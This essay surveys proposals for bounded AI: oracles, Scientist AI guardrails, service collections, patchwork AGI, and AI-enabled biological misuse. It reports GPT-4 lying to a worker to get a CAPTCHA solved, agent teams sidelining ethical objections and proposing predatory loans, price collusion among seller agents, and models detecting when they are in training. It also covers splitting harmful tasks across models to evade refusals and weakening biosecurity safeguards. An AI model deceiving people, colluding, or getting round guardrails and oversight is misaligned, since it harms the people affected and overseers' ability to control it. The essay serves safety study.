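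This assumes that training scores the oracle on what happens after people read its answers. A model that learns only from a fixed set of old records never gets a reward for causing an event. The incentive could return if the developer kept training the model on how its published forecasts turned out.

People who ask about dangers usually want a prediction that they can keep from coming true, the opposite of a self-fulfilling one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls this a "self-negating" prophecy. For example, a good flood warning might lead a town to repair its levee and so prevent the flood. An oracle scored on the actual outcome would lose points for this useful warning because the predicted flood never came.

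### Plans that give the AI more power

In the online post *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that the best plan a tool AI can suggest may be to turn the AI into an agent. A good plan makes good use of the resources available to the person who asked for it, and the AI is one of those resources. The more capable the AI is, the more useful it would be as an agent.

Suppose a city asks an AI tool for the best plan to reduce traffic delays on a fixed budget. Adjusting the traffic lights once would reduce delays by 10%, while letting the AI adjust them every minute would reduce delays by 25%. A tool that ranks plans by their results would recommend the second, even if it had no desire to control anything.

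The argument depends on three conditions: training rewards plans for their predicted results, the tool treats itself as an available resource, and people carry out the plan. City officials could see what this plan involves and refuse. Armstrong's more worrying case is a complicated plan that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, which the officials might not notice.

A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop wouldn't create an agent that carries on forever. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be dangerous. Other commenters found the scenario too vague, since existing tools had not turned themselves into agents. One of them asked the question that now seems most relevant: how to keep people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seems like a good idea, just as the traffic plan is tempting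 because it would work.

### Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs intended to be safe even if the oracle is an intelligent agent that would manipulate its users if it could gain from doing so. The first is the counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody will ever read it. It could work as follows:

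1. The oracle writes an answer, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random device occasionally triggers an "erasure event", which hides the answer from everyone.
3. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If there is no erasure, people read the answer, and the oracle gets no reward.

If erasure has probability *e*, the expected reward is:

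*e* × (expected accuracy if nobody reads the answer) + (1 − *e*) × 0

The second term is zero for every answer, so the oracle can't gain anything by influencing a reader. In the bank example, its best answer is 10%, the chance of failure if nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world no longer influences the oracle's reward.

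The design is well suited to warnings. It can predict a flood that would happen if nobody read the warning, and readers can prevent it. But it is less useful when people need to know what will happen after they read the answer. If a company asked how its competitors would respond to a plan based on the oracle's advice, the oracle would forecast a world in which the company never saw that advice.

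Learning may also be slow. If the device erases one answer in 100, only the erased answer provides a reward signal, and the users never receive it. An automatic system must also be able to measure the outcome later.

Some questions remain dangerous even if the oracle has no incentive to manipulate people. Suppose someone asks it to predict the text of a scientific paper from ten years in the future. If a hostile AI would have written that paper, an accurate prediction would give people the hostile AI's text, which could be manipulative.

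*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle that ignores all the effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety, but that training is unlikely to produce one by default and nobody knows how to make it do so reliably. The counterfactual design's safety also depends partly on how the model represents the counterfactual internally and on whether there are other oracles. If ten copies answer the same question and an erasure hides only one answer, people will still act on the other nine.

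Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can contain. A doctor might give the oracle a list of eight possible diagnoses and ask it to choose one. The choice conveys three bits of information (2³ = 8), which is too little for a persuasive argument, so the oracle has little means of manipulating the doctor. Its reward depends on whether the diagnosis was correct and ends with that case, so it has no reason to prepare for later questions.

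This design requires people to think of the possible answers first, so the oracle can select a known treatment but can't invent one. Even a short answer can be harmful. The oracle needs only one bit to predict that a bank will fail, so the design is safe only if every answer on the list would be safe to act on.

*Contest*, an online competition offering $1,000 for good questions to ask these oracles, noted that users couldn't ask whatever they liked or have long discussions to clarify their terms. It predicted that careful users could still get a surprising amount of useful work from the oracles.

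### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to train a system that is highly intelligent but never becomes an agent. His proposal is more ambitious than the two oracle designs, which try to remove an agent's reasons to manipulate people.

He and his colleagues describe the system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and "affordances", or ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only affordance would be to estimate probabilities. They think removing either goals or affordances should be enough to prevent most loss-of-control risks, but they restrict both because agency comes in degrees.

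The system has two parts. The first is a world model, which proposes theories about what caused the observations in its data. It weights each theory by how short it is and how well it explains the data:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

The second part is an inference machine. It takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories according to their weights.

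Suppose a chemist asks whether a new reaction will release a toxic gas. Two theories explain past experiments equally well, but the first is two bits shorter, so it gets four times as much weight. The weights are therefore 0.8 and 0.2. The first theory gives a 1% chance of toxic gas, and the second gives a 60% chance. The system's answer is:

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.128, or 12.8%

A system that relied only on the best theory would have estimated 1%. Averaging also takes the less likely theory into account, which matters when a mistake could kill someone.

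No computer could calculate the average exactly with a realistic number of theories, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the average, using artificial examples from the world model. More computation should make the network more accurate, even without new real-world data. The network has no memory of earlier questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next.

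Scientist AI also needs training data in a different form. An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, including their lies and their desire to survive. Scientist AI's training data would record most text as a claim by a particular person or organization. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The system would record that the company said this, then use all its evidence to estimate whether the product is safe.

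To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, a user could ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, as with a counterfactual oracle. A second copy of Scientist AI could then judge whether revealing the answer would cause harm. Asking the counterfactual question doesn't work if the imagined situation contradicts what the system already knows, because the probability is then undefined and the system could give any answer without being wrong.

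### Scientist AI as a check on agents

Bengio and his colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would check each action that an agent proposed:

1. The world model generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule, such as "do not endanger the public".
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them.
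3. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

With a threshold of 5%, it would block an agent from starting the chemist's reaction, which has a 12.8% chance of releasing toxic gas. The designers don't need to agree on one exact meaning for the rule, which is an advantage over methods that require a perfect definition of harm.

The guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might get around it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes fine-tuning an existing language model as a temporary guardrail, then replacing it with a Scientist AI trained from scratch.

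The paper also acknowledges that a user could turn Scientist AI, which has no goals of its own, into an agent by choosing a goal, repeatedly asking what an agent with that goal would do next, and having another program carry out each answer. A malicious user could also supply a harmful goal by asking for help with a weapon.

### What LawZero has shown

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the most detailed safety argument for Scientist AI so far and renames the system's main parts. An "Explainer" suggests statements that would help answer a question, such as the steps of a proof, and a "Predictor" estimates whether each is true.

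The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing in training may reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A developer couldn't compare ten versions of the Predictor and keep the one whose forecasts led to the best outcomes. The developer could record those outcomes as data for a later model, but only as ordinary observations to explain.

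Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would be too likely to cause a specified harm even with a guardrail:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Possible Predictors can be grouped by how far they are from the ideal one, as measured by the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such Predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

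These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a difficult harmful plan would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which random mistakes would rarely do. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards the harm.

The argument for *R* seems easier to accept than the one for *C*. Randomly chosen networks almost never do anything complicated, whether harmful or useful, yet training reliably finds useful ones. The important question is whether training for accuracy could also favor hidden goals by accident. The theorem can't rule this out, because it assumes that the effect is limited.

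It also doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, agents built around the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. Bengio and colleagues specify how the system should separate facts from claims, but don't provide a complete algorithm for doing so. They haven't tested whether a Predictor trained this way would be as capable as an ordinary language model.

LawZero's *Research* page describes a related experiment in which researchers disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models at one sentence of a text. The models, which had 8 billion to 32 billion weights, could easily identify the sentence. Some could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers use during training. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training, which would make its behavior there a less reliable guide to how it behaves elsewhere.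 The experiment isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

The page doesn't list a finished Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, and called them essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

### Criticisms of Scientist AI

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticizes the use of Scientist AI as a guardrail. Its theorems show that, under certain conditions, a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model. Bengio and his colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, but this raises the further objection that if a trustworthy system is just as capable and costs about as much to run, there is no reason to use the untrusted agent.

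It may still make sense to use an agent with a guardrail, because the agent may be better at carrying out long tasks, even if it is no better at judging them. People may also already have the agent and want to make it safer. Neither is a strong reason if the agent's main advantage is speed and the guardrail has to spend a long time on every action.

A second criticism is that the Predictor's answers may not reflect its internal beliefs. Making them do so is the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge." Scientist AI has to express its reasoning as statements that it also assigns probabilities to, so a false explanation should lead to inconsistencies that training penalizes. Bengio and colleagues admit that this is only a partial solution, because a network might have beliefs that it can't put into words.

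*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, predicts that even a successful Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failures as agents. That seems too strong for the Predictor alone, since a system that never earns reward for outcomes lacks one of the main causes of those failures. The claim is more persuasive about the whole system, which includes the software that chooses questions and uses the answers, because that software could pursue an unsafe goal even if the Predictor is honest.

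Consequence-invariance may also be hard to maintain in a business. A company could follow the rule within each training run, then drop the models that customers disliked and develop the popular ones further. Over many generations, this would select models for their effects on people, even though no single training run did.

### The person who approves

Oracles, tools and agents that ask for permission all depend on a person's judgment. That is a problem if the system is better at persuading people than they are at resisting it. Chatbots can shift people's opinions and may also influence their behavior. If Anyone Builds It recounts how GPT-4 thought of a way to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model told the worker that it wasn't a robot and that it had a vision impairment.

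In the same way, an AI system needs no access to a bank account if it can persuade the account's owner to make a payment. The case suggests that a system may keep some influence without its tools, but a single case doesn't show how persuasive AI systems are, or that they will try to manipulate the people who supervise them.

A reviewer who has stopped paying attention may approve a harmful request without being persuaded. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. A harmful request arrives about once every five days, so on most days careful checking finds nothing. If the reviewer starts reading only one request in ten carefully, and recognizes 90% of the harmful ones among those, she will stop only 9% of all harmful requests, though the company's records will show that a person approved every action.

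A company could require approval only for requests that involve spending money, deleting data or contacting outsiders. If only ten of the 200 daily requests do, the reviewer might have time to read them all. She would then stop 90% of the harmful ones. However, an agent can sometimes do harm through a series of steps that each look routine, and she might see none of them.

The reviewer also needs to understand what she is approving. A request to "update a configuration file" could mean fixing a printing error or switching off a security check. If the agent writes the description, she is relying on the system she is supposed to be checking. She could read the file, but that may take longer than making the change herself, which removes much of the reason for having an agent.

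Some companies may replace the reviewer with another program. This can fail, as it did in GPT-6 Astra's test, where the agent sometimes took an automatic reply as permission to attack. A guardrail that estimated each action's risk would be better than an automatic reply, and could send only doubtful cases to a person. That person would still need information that the agent hadn't written, such as the file itself or a record of which computers the agent had contacted.

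## What happens when bounded systems are combined

A company that uses AI usually uses more than one system. One program might draft contracts, another write code and a third pay invoices, while ordinary software passes work between them. Even if each program is strictly bounded, the combined system may not be. The argument from missing capabilities relies on the assumption that a bounded system can't get what it lacks from elsewhere, but another AI system is an obvious source.

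Researchers disagree about whether combining bounded systems is desirable. Some would build powerful AI out of limited parts, because people can monitor what the parts send each other. Others expect the combined system to behave much like the unbounded agent that the limits were meant to prevent.

### Comprehensive AI Services

The engineer Eric Drexler argued for building AI from limited parts in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), using a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service, according to the wiki page *AI Services (CAIS)*, delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". For example, a translation service takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Knowing a lot about history, psychology and chemistry would make it a better translator but wouldn't give it any goal beyond translating that text.

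The collection can cover every task because it includes services that develop new ones. If a customer needs something that doesn't exist yet, development services interpret the request, suggest designs, build and test a system, and monitor it in use. AI research consists of tasks that people do, so services could gradually take it over. AI services would then improve AI technology without any single system rewriting its own code.

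Drexler gives several reasons why no system in this arrangement needs an open-ended goal. A system with a short, bounded task has little use for self-preservation or extra resources, however intelligent it is. Developers who optimize it for quality and efficiency push it to spend computation only on that task. A group of services isn't automatically an agent, since its members can compete with and criticize one another. If services can do everything a self-improving general agent could, he sees little reason to build the agent.

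He acknowledges that the services could do harm by helping people build dangerous agents, giving more power to malicious users and making products more addictive. He also expects familiar instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, to arise in some systems as "tropisms", much as a plant grows toward light without intending to. He leaves open what would make a collection of services start to behave like an agent.

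### Would a single agent do better?

Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on CAIS* that the CAIS model faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with an integrated agent.

He doubts that many complex tasks divide cleanly. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how to split that work between one service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, merging the services may be more efficient, and would produce the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

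Something also has to choose the services and combine them for each new job. Ngo argues that this "overseer" would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a project for a very long time, so it would be hard to keep its task bounded. If the overseer had its own goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case their disagreement is about how well such an overseer would perform.

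Competition makes the problem worse. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep her. It might then connect the services and tell them to maximize shareholder value, which is an open-ended goal. By Ngo's account, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Both accept, then, that people could give an open-ended goal to a collection of services that had none, which narrows their dispute considerably.

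A defender of the model can reply that the company could keep its chief executive. Checking a plan takes far less time than writing one, so keeping her might slow the company only a little. But her role would then be roughly that of a board of directors, which can dismiss a chief executive but doesn't run the company.

Ngo finds it plausible that services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. He still thinks, though with less confidence, that safety researchers should focus on unified agents, because he expects such agents to overtake the services eventually and thinks they are more likely to cause a catastrophe. Reducing a 50% risk by a tenth, for example, removes five percentage points, which is more than the 4.5 removed by reducing a 5% risk by nine-tenths.

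Drexler reassessed his report in 2023. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but a single language model could now translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He thought his framework still applied, because developers were adapting general models to narrow roles with prompts and further training. He conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and he now expected people to build them. He also conceded that language models could play the part of a dangerous agent, regardless of what the theory of rational goals predicted. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be safer or more valuable than an organization of task-focused ones.

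Language models weaken the safety case more than they weaken the forecast. Translation software in 2019 could only translate, but a language model used for translation is limited to that task only by its instructions, like the insurance chatbot in the first section.

### A shop run by four services

Suppose an online shop that sells bicycle lights uses four AI services:

- The planner reads last week's records and lists up to ten tasks for the coming week.
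- The coder makes one requested change to the website.
- The negotiator agrees on terms with one supplier.
- The payment service pays any invoice that matches a contract, up to $500. Larger invoices wait for the owner.

No service keeps any memory after its job ends, and none can do another's work. A simple scheduling program with no AI in it starts the planner every Monday with the instruction to increase profit, then passes each task to the right service.

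The shop has an open-ended goal, although none of its four services does. The planner stops when it finishes its list, but a week later the scheduler restarts it with a file of results. The file also gives the shop a memory that none of the services has.

In the third week, the records show that large invoices are causing delays. The planner adds "speed up supplier payments" to its list, and the negotiator arranges for a supplier to bill in installments of $480. Forty installments come to $19,200, none of which the owner has approved, although each payment was within the payment service's limit. Later, a fault at the payment company costs the shop a day's sales. The planner asks for a second payment company and the coder connects one, so the owner can no longer stop the business by freezing one account.

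Each service did a sensible job, and the shop became harder to stop even though none of them tried to escape the owner's control. This is roughly what Drexler means by a tropism.

| Bound | In each service | In the whole shop |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The coder can't negotiate, and the negotiator can't program | Covers whatever any of the four can do, but a subject that all four lack is still missing unless the shop buys help |
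| Skill | Each works as well as a competent employee | Each step stays at that level, but the shop works all night and on many jobs at once |
| Task | Every job ends | Lost, because the scheduler keeps starting new jobs |
| Autonomy | No invoice above $500 without approval | Holds for each invoice, but not for the total |

A limit is more likely to keep working if it applies to something the services share. If the owner's bank allowed only $2,000 a week to leave the business across all its accounts, splitting the invoices would not get around the limit. She could also set the scheduler to stop after four weeks, which would give the whole shop a task bound.

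### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply similar reasoning to networks of agents. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents that individually lack it.

A group of bounded agents can produce a financial report even if none of them could do so alone. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes and runs code to analyze trends. A coordinating agent hands out the work and writes the summary.

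Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favor groups of specialized agents. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses have reason to use cheaper specialists and software that sends each job to the right one. Shared technical standards let agents find and call one another. General ability could then accumulate slowly, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator, even if none of the other agents changes. Agents in the network could also hire people for physical work or rare expertise. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and gave people only narrow tasks.

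Testing each agent separately would miss this ability, because it exists only in the combination. If the network formed spontaneously, no developer would be responsible for testing the whole. Testing every combination is impractical, since just twenty agents can form more than a million groups of two or more. Tomašev and colleagues would instead monitor the network for tasks that groups routinely solve but no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information and stay together, which might be the core of a new system.

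*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formalizes the problem by defining a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a forbidden set. It then constructs two agents that never make such a request on their own, whatever input they receive. When they can send each other numbers, the pair does request a forbidden program. The agents are contrived, so the proof doesn't show how often real combinations fail, but it does show that we can't infer that a system is safe just because each of its agents is safe on its own.

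People can also exploit combinations on purpose. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that someone can split a harmful task among models that are each safe alone, and succeed much more often than with any one of them. A capable model may be safe because it refuses harmful requests, and a weak model because it lacks the skill. Someone can use the capable model for the difficult but harmless parts of the task and the weak model for the easy but harmful parts. Better refusal training wouldn't prevent this, because the capable model never has to produce anything harmful. A developer's test results can also go out of date when another company releases a new model.

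Whether general intelligence will arrive first as a patchwork of bounded systems is much less certain. Tomašev and colleagues based their case partly on the weakness of individual agents, most of which then had time horizons of under three hours on software tasks. Within six months, METR's estimate for the best model had passed 16 hours. That favors Ngo's expectation that integrated systems will win, though a highly capable model could also coordinate other systems very well.

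### Evidence from groups of agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a group led by Anthropic researchers, reports the most detailed experiment. The researchers compared single agents with teams built from the same model on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks in which profit or efficiency conflicted with ethics. The consulting tasks drew on real cases in which US federal agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. In the teams, agents with roles such as research director and cost analyst emailed one another and produced a joint proposal.

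On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics, which for the consulting tasks meant following principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. In one task, a regional bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and suggested financial health programs instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. Shen and colleagues report the scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

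| Loan task | Business score | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Team | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Across the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Refusals explain only part of this lead. A single agent that refuses a job gets a perfect ethics score and a very low business score, but single agents still led by 2.27 points on ethics after the researchers removed all refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams found the same gap.

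The agents' messages suggest how the gap arose. Agents searching the web or projecting revenue focused on their own part and neglected the overall problem. When some agents raised ethical objections, others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. In the software teams, no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole product, much as nobody in the bicycle shop was responsible for the total. Adding a review step alone did not eliminate the gap.

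The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The gap was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. It was also smaller for models from other companies, but those followed the constitution less closely from the start. Better training of individual agents may therefore solve part of the problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that such studies don't establish that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Teamwork may have brought out a weakness that each agent already had.

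Agents can cause problems together without sharing a goal. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which seller agents gradually came to keep prices high without any explicit channel for agreeing to do so. Conditions for collusion are much better among sellers who meet repeatedly in the same market than among the systems Drexler had in mind when he argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. Those were question-answering systems with different roles, which compete to expose one another's errors and don't remember past encounters. *Worse Together* (2026) found that group results can suffer when each user has a separate agent. It contrasts such groups with the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which shared the goal of solving a security task.

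*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system in a controlled copy of its intended setting. These failures often need time to develop and spread, and a week's trial of the bicycle shop would have found nothing wrong, so the test has to run for many rounds.

### Whether a network is easier to control

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with one another inside a controlled market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls such markets "sandbox economies" and classifies them partly by how permeable their boundaries are. At one extreme, an experimental market is sealed off. At the other, agents simply take part in the human economy. The market in *Distributional AGI Safety* would be somewhere between the two, with rules such as these:

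- Agents reach outside data through approved channels, and people check their outputs before these affect the real world.
- Every agent has an identity that nobody can forge, linked to a legal owner.
- An agent deposits money before taking on high-stakes work, and forfeits it if an independent overseer finds malice or negligence.
- Agents pay for costs they impose on others, such as filling a shared database with duplicates.
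- Automatic "circuit breakers" slow or stop activity if transactions surge or one group takes over scarce resources.
- If a group's abilities jump suddenly, the market isolates it and limits its computing power.

Most of these rules, like the cap on the shop's weekly spending, apply to the network or to dealings within it, so they don't depend on any one agent's restraint. Tomašev and colleagues would combine them with safety standards for individual agents, constant monitoring, and laws on liability and insurance. They hope that one layer will catch what another misses, but this works only if the layers tend to fail for different reasons.

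They acknowledge serious difficulties. Every channel that makes the market useful can also let harm out, which they call the "leakage problem". Human checkers may be unable to keep up with the volume. Agents with rigorous safety checks may cost more and lose business to careless ones. Agents may also learn to stay just below a threshold, like the shop's $480 invoices, so some triggers would have to be secret. Whoever took control of the market's central machinery, whether a person or the patchwork AGI itself, could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon. The rules also do nothing about agents outside the market, and many already work on the open internet.

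Even so, Tomašev and colleagues think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than they can interpret a neural network. Aguirre goes further in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, and recommends composite systems as a way to get powerful AI while keeping people in control. AI components and ordinary software would work together in ways that people can monitor. Some components might be impossible to interpret, but none would be close to AGI, and only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. He accepts that this may take more engineering than training one enormous network, but hopes that legal limits on computation would make such a network impractical, so that the safer composite design would also be easier to build.

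Aguirre's composite has a designer who chooses the parts, decides how they communicate and can switch the system off. A spontaneous patchwork has no designer, so it can be dangerous even if Aguirre is right about designed composites. Shen and colleagues' consulting teams had designers, and the agents communicated in readable emails. The researchers could follow how objections disappeared from the discussion, which would have been much harder inside a single network, and this partly supports Aguirre. But the teams also behaved worse than the single agents. The study doesn't test his proposal directly, because every team member was a copy of the same general model, while he wants components with real limits.

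Readable messages also help only if somebody understands their combined effect. The bicycle shop's owner could open any of the forty invoices and find an ordinary $480 bill from a real supplier under a valid contract. She would have to look at them together to see that her approval no longer mattered.

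## Fields in which one kind of skill is enough for a catastrophe

A domain bound gives little protection when the domain itself is dangerous. For example, a model that understands only viruses has a very strict domain bound but could still be dangerous.

Unlike a takeover, misuse may require the AI to have only one skill. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that loss of control depends on AGI, but that expertise in a single dangerous field is enough for a disaster. It compares a system with such expertise to a toddler with a gun.

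Expertise alone rarely causes harm. Thousands of people know enough virology to be dangerous in principle, but nearly all of them would also need a laboratory, materials, time and a motive. The risk that remains after limiting an AI system to one domain therefore depends on what else someone needs to turn skill in that domain into harm. These requirements are very different for biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

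### Design tools and assistants in biology

Two kinds of AI are relevant to biological weapons. Biological design tools learn from data such as DNA sequences and protein structures. Smith, Rose and colleagues call them "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. AlphaFold is the best-known example. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learned biology along with many other subjects, and can explain a procedure or suggest why an experiment failed.

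*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) describes how biosecurity researchers first divided the risks of AI. Assistants "raise the floor" by giving novices access to knowledge that used to take years to acquire, while design tools "raise the ceiling" by helping experts create something worse than they could have before.

Limiting a tool to one domain does not reduce the second risk, because the hazard lies within that domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early demonstration in which researchers took a tool for making molecules less toxic and, without going outside its domain, used it to make them more toxic.

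Some specialists worry more about biological design tools than about chatbots. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools may pose greater risks and will probably need their own policy. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considered the effect of current chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, but thought this could change as models made specifically for biology improve. He was quoted in a *New York Times* analysis, which the Greek news site Enikos reported on in September 2026.

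Researchers have already used one of those models to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, the first time AI had designed something on the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. AI designs often fail, so someone has to make and test them to find the ones that work.

### How many tools are worrying

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compiled an index of AI tools for biology. They searched for tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, puts the total at 1,131 tools from 76 countries, while *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, gives 1,107. The researchers then selected 57 of the most advanced tools and assessed what each could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

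| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pathogen evade immunity. Vaccine designers want the same predictions, so it is hard to restrict the tools without slowing down medicine. Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source, so their developers can't take them back.

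The 23% figure applies to 57 tools that the researchers chose because they were advanced, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of all biological AI is dangerous. The rating also takes availability into account, so a tool can get a worse rating because it is free to download. Most importantly, the index ranks tools by concern and doesn't estimate how much they raise anyone's chance of making a weapon.

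Researchers disagree about that likelihood. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites one group that thinks today's biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk, and others who think AI will very probably make malicious people more capable. The first group also points out that there are few robust models of biological risk, which should make both sides less confident.

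There is less doubt that the tools have few protections. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Righetti and colleagues report that more than 100 researchers have endorsed testing such models for biosecurity risks before release, but developers have tested fewer than 2.5% of releases this way.

### When an assistant operates the tool

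The division between floor and ceiling depends on design tools being hard to use. If running a tool takes expertise in computational biology, a novice cannot use it, even if it is free.

General AI agents are weakening this barrier, because they can run design tools for people who don't know how to use them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, treats the combination of agents and tools as a risk in its own right, while noting that many biological tools are purely analytical or defensive. This is another case of the substitution problem, in which an assistant that can't design a protein by itself uses a tool that can, and supplies the planning and conversation that the tool lacks.

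Agents may also help people modify the tools. In a small case study, Righetti and colleagues found that a coding agent could help an experienced AI engineer with no biology background weaken a safeguard on an open biological model. They judged the danger low, since other public models were already better at the relevant tasks. The case doesn't show that someone without that engineering experience could do the same, but it suggests that safeguards which rely on coding being difficult won't last.

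### Whether assistants help novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on novices comes from a laboratory experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

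The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Group | Completed the core tasks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and AI models | 4 of 77 | 5.2% |
| Internet only | 5 of 76 | 6.6% |

The difference is one person, which could easily be due to chance. The models did seem to help with some parts. When growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

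After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The finding of "no significant difference" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers designed the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. The work was much harder than they expected, and so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a huge effect from those models, but not against a moderate one.

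The models were from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

### Hands, advice and materials

AI improved people's performance far more on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, lists one in which novices working only on a computer were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it.

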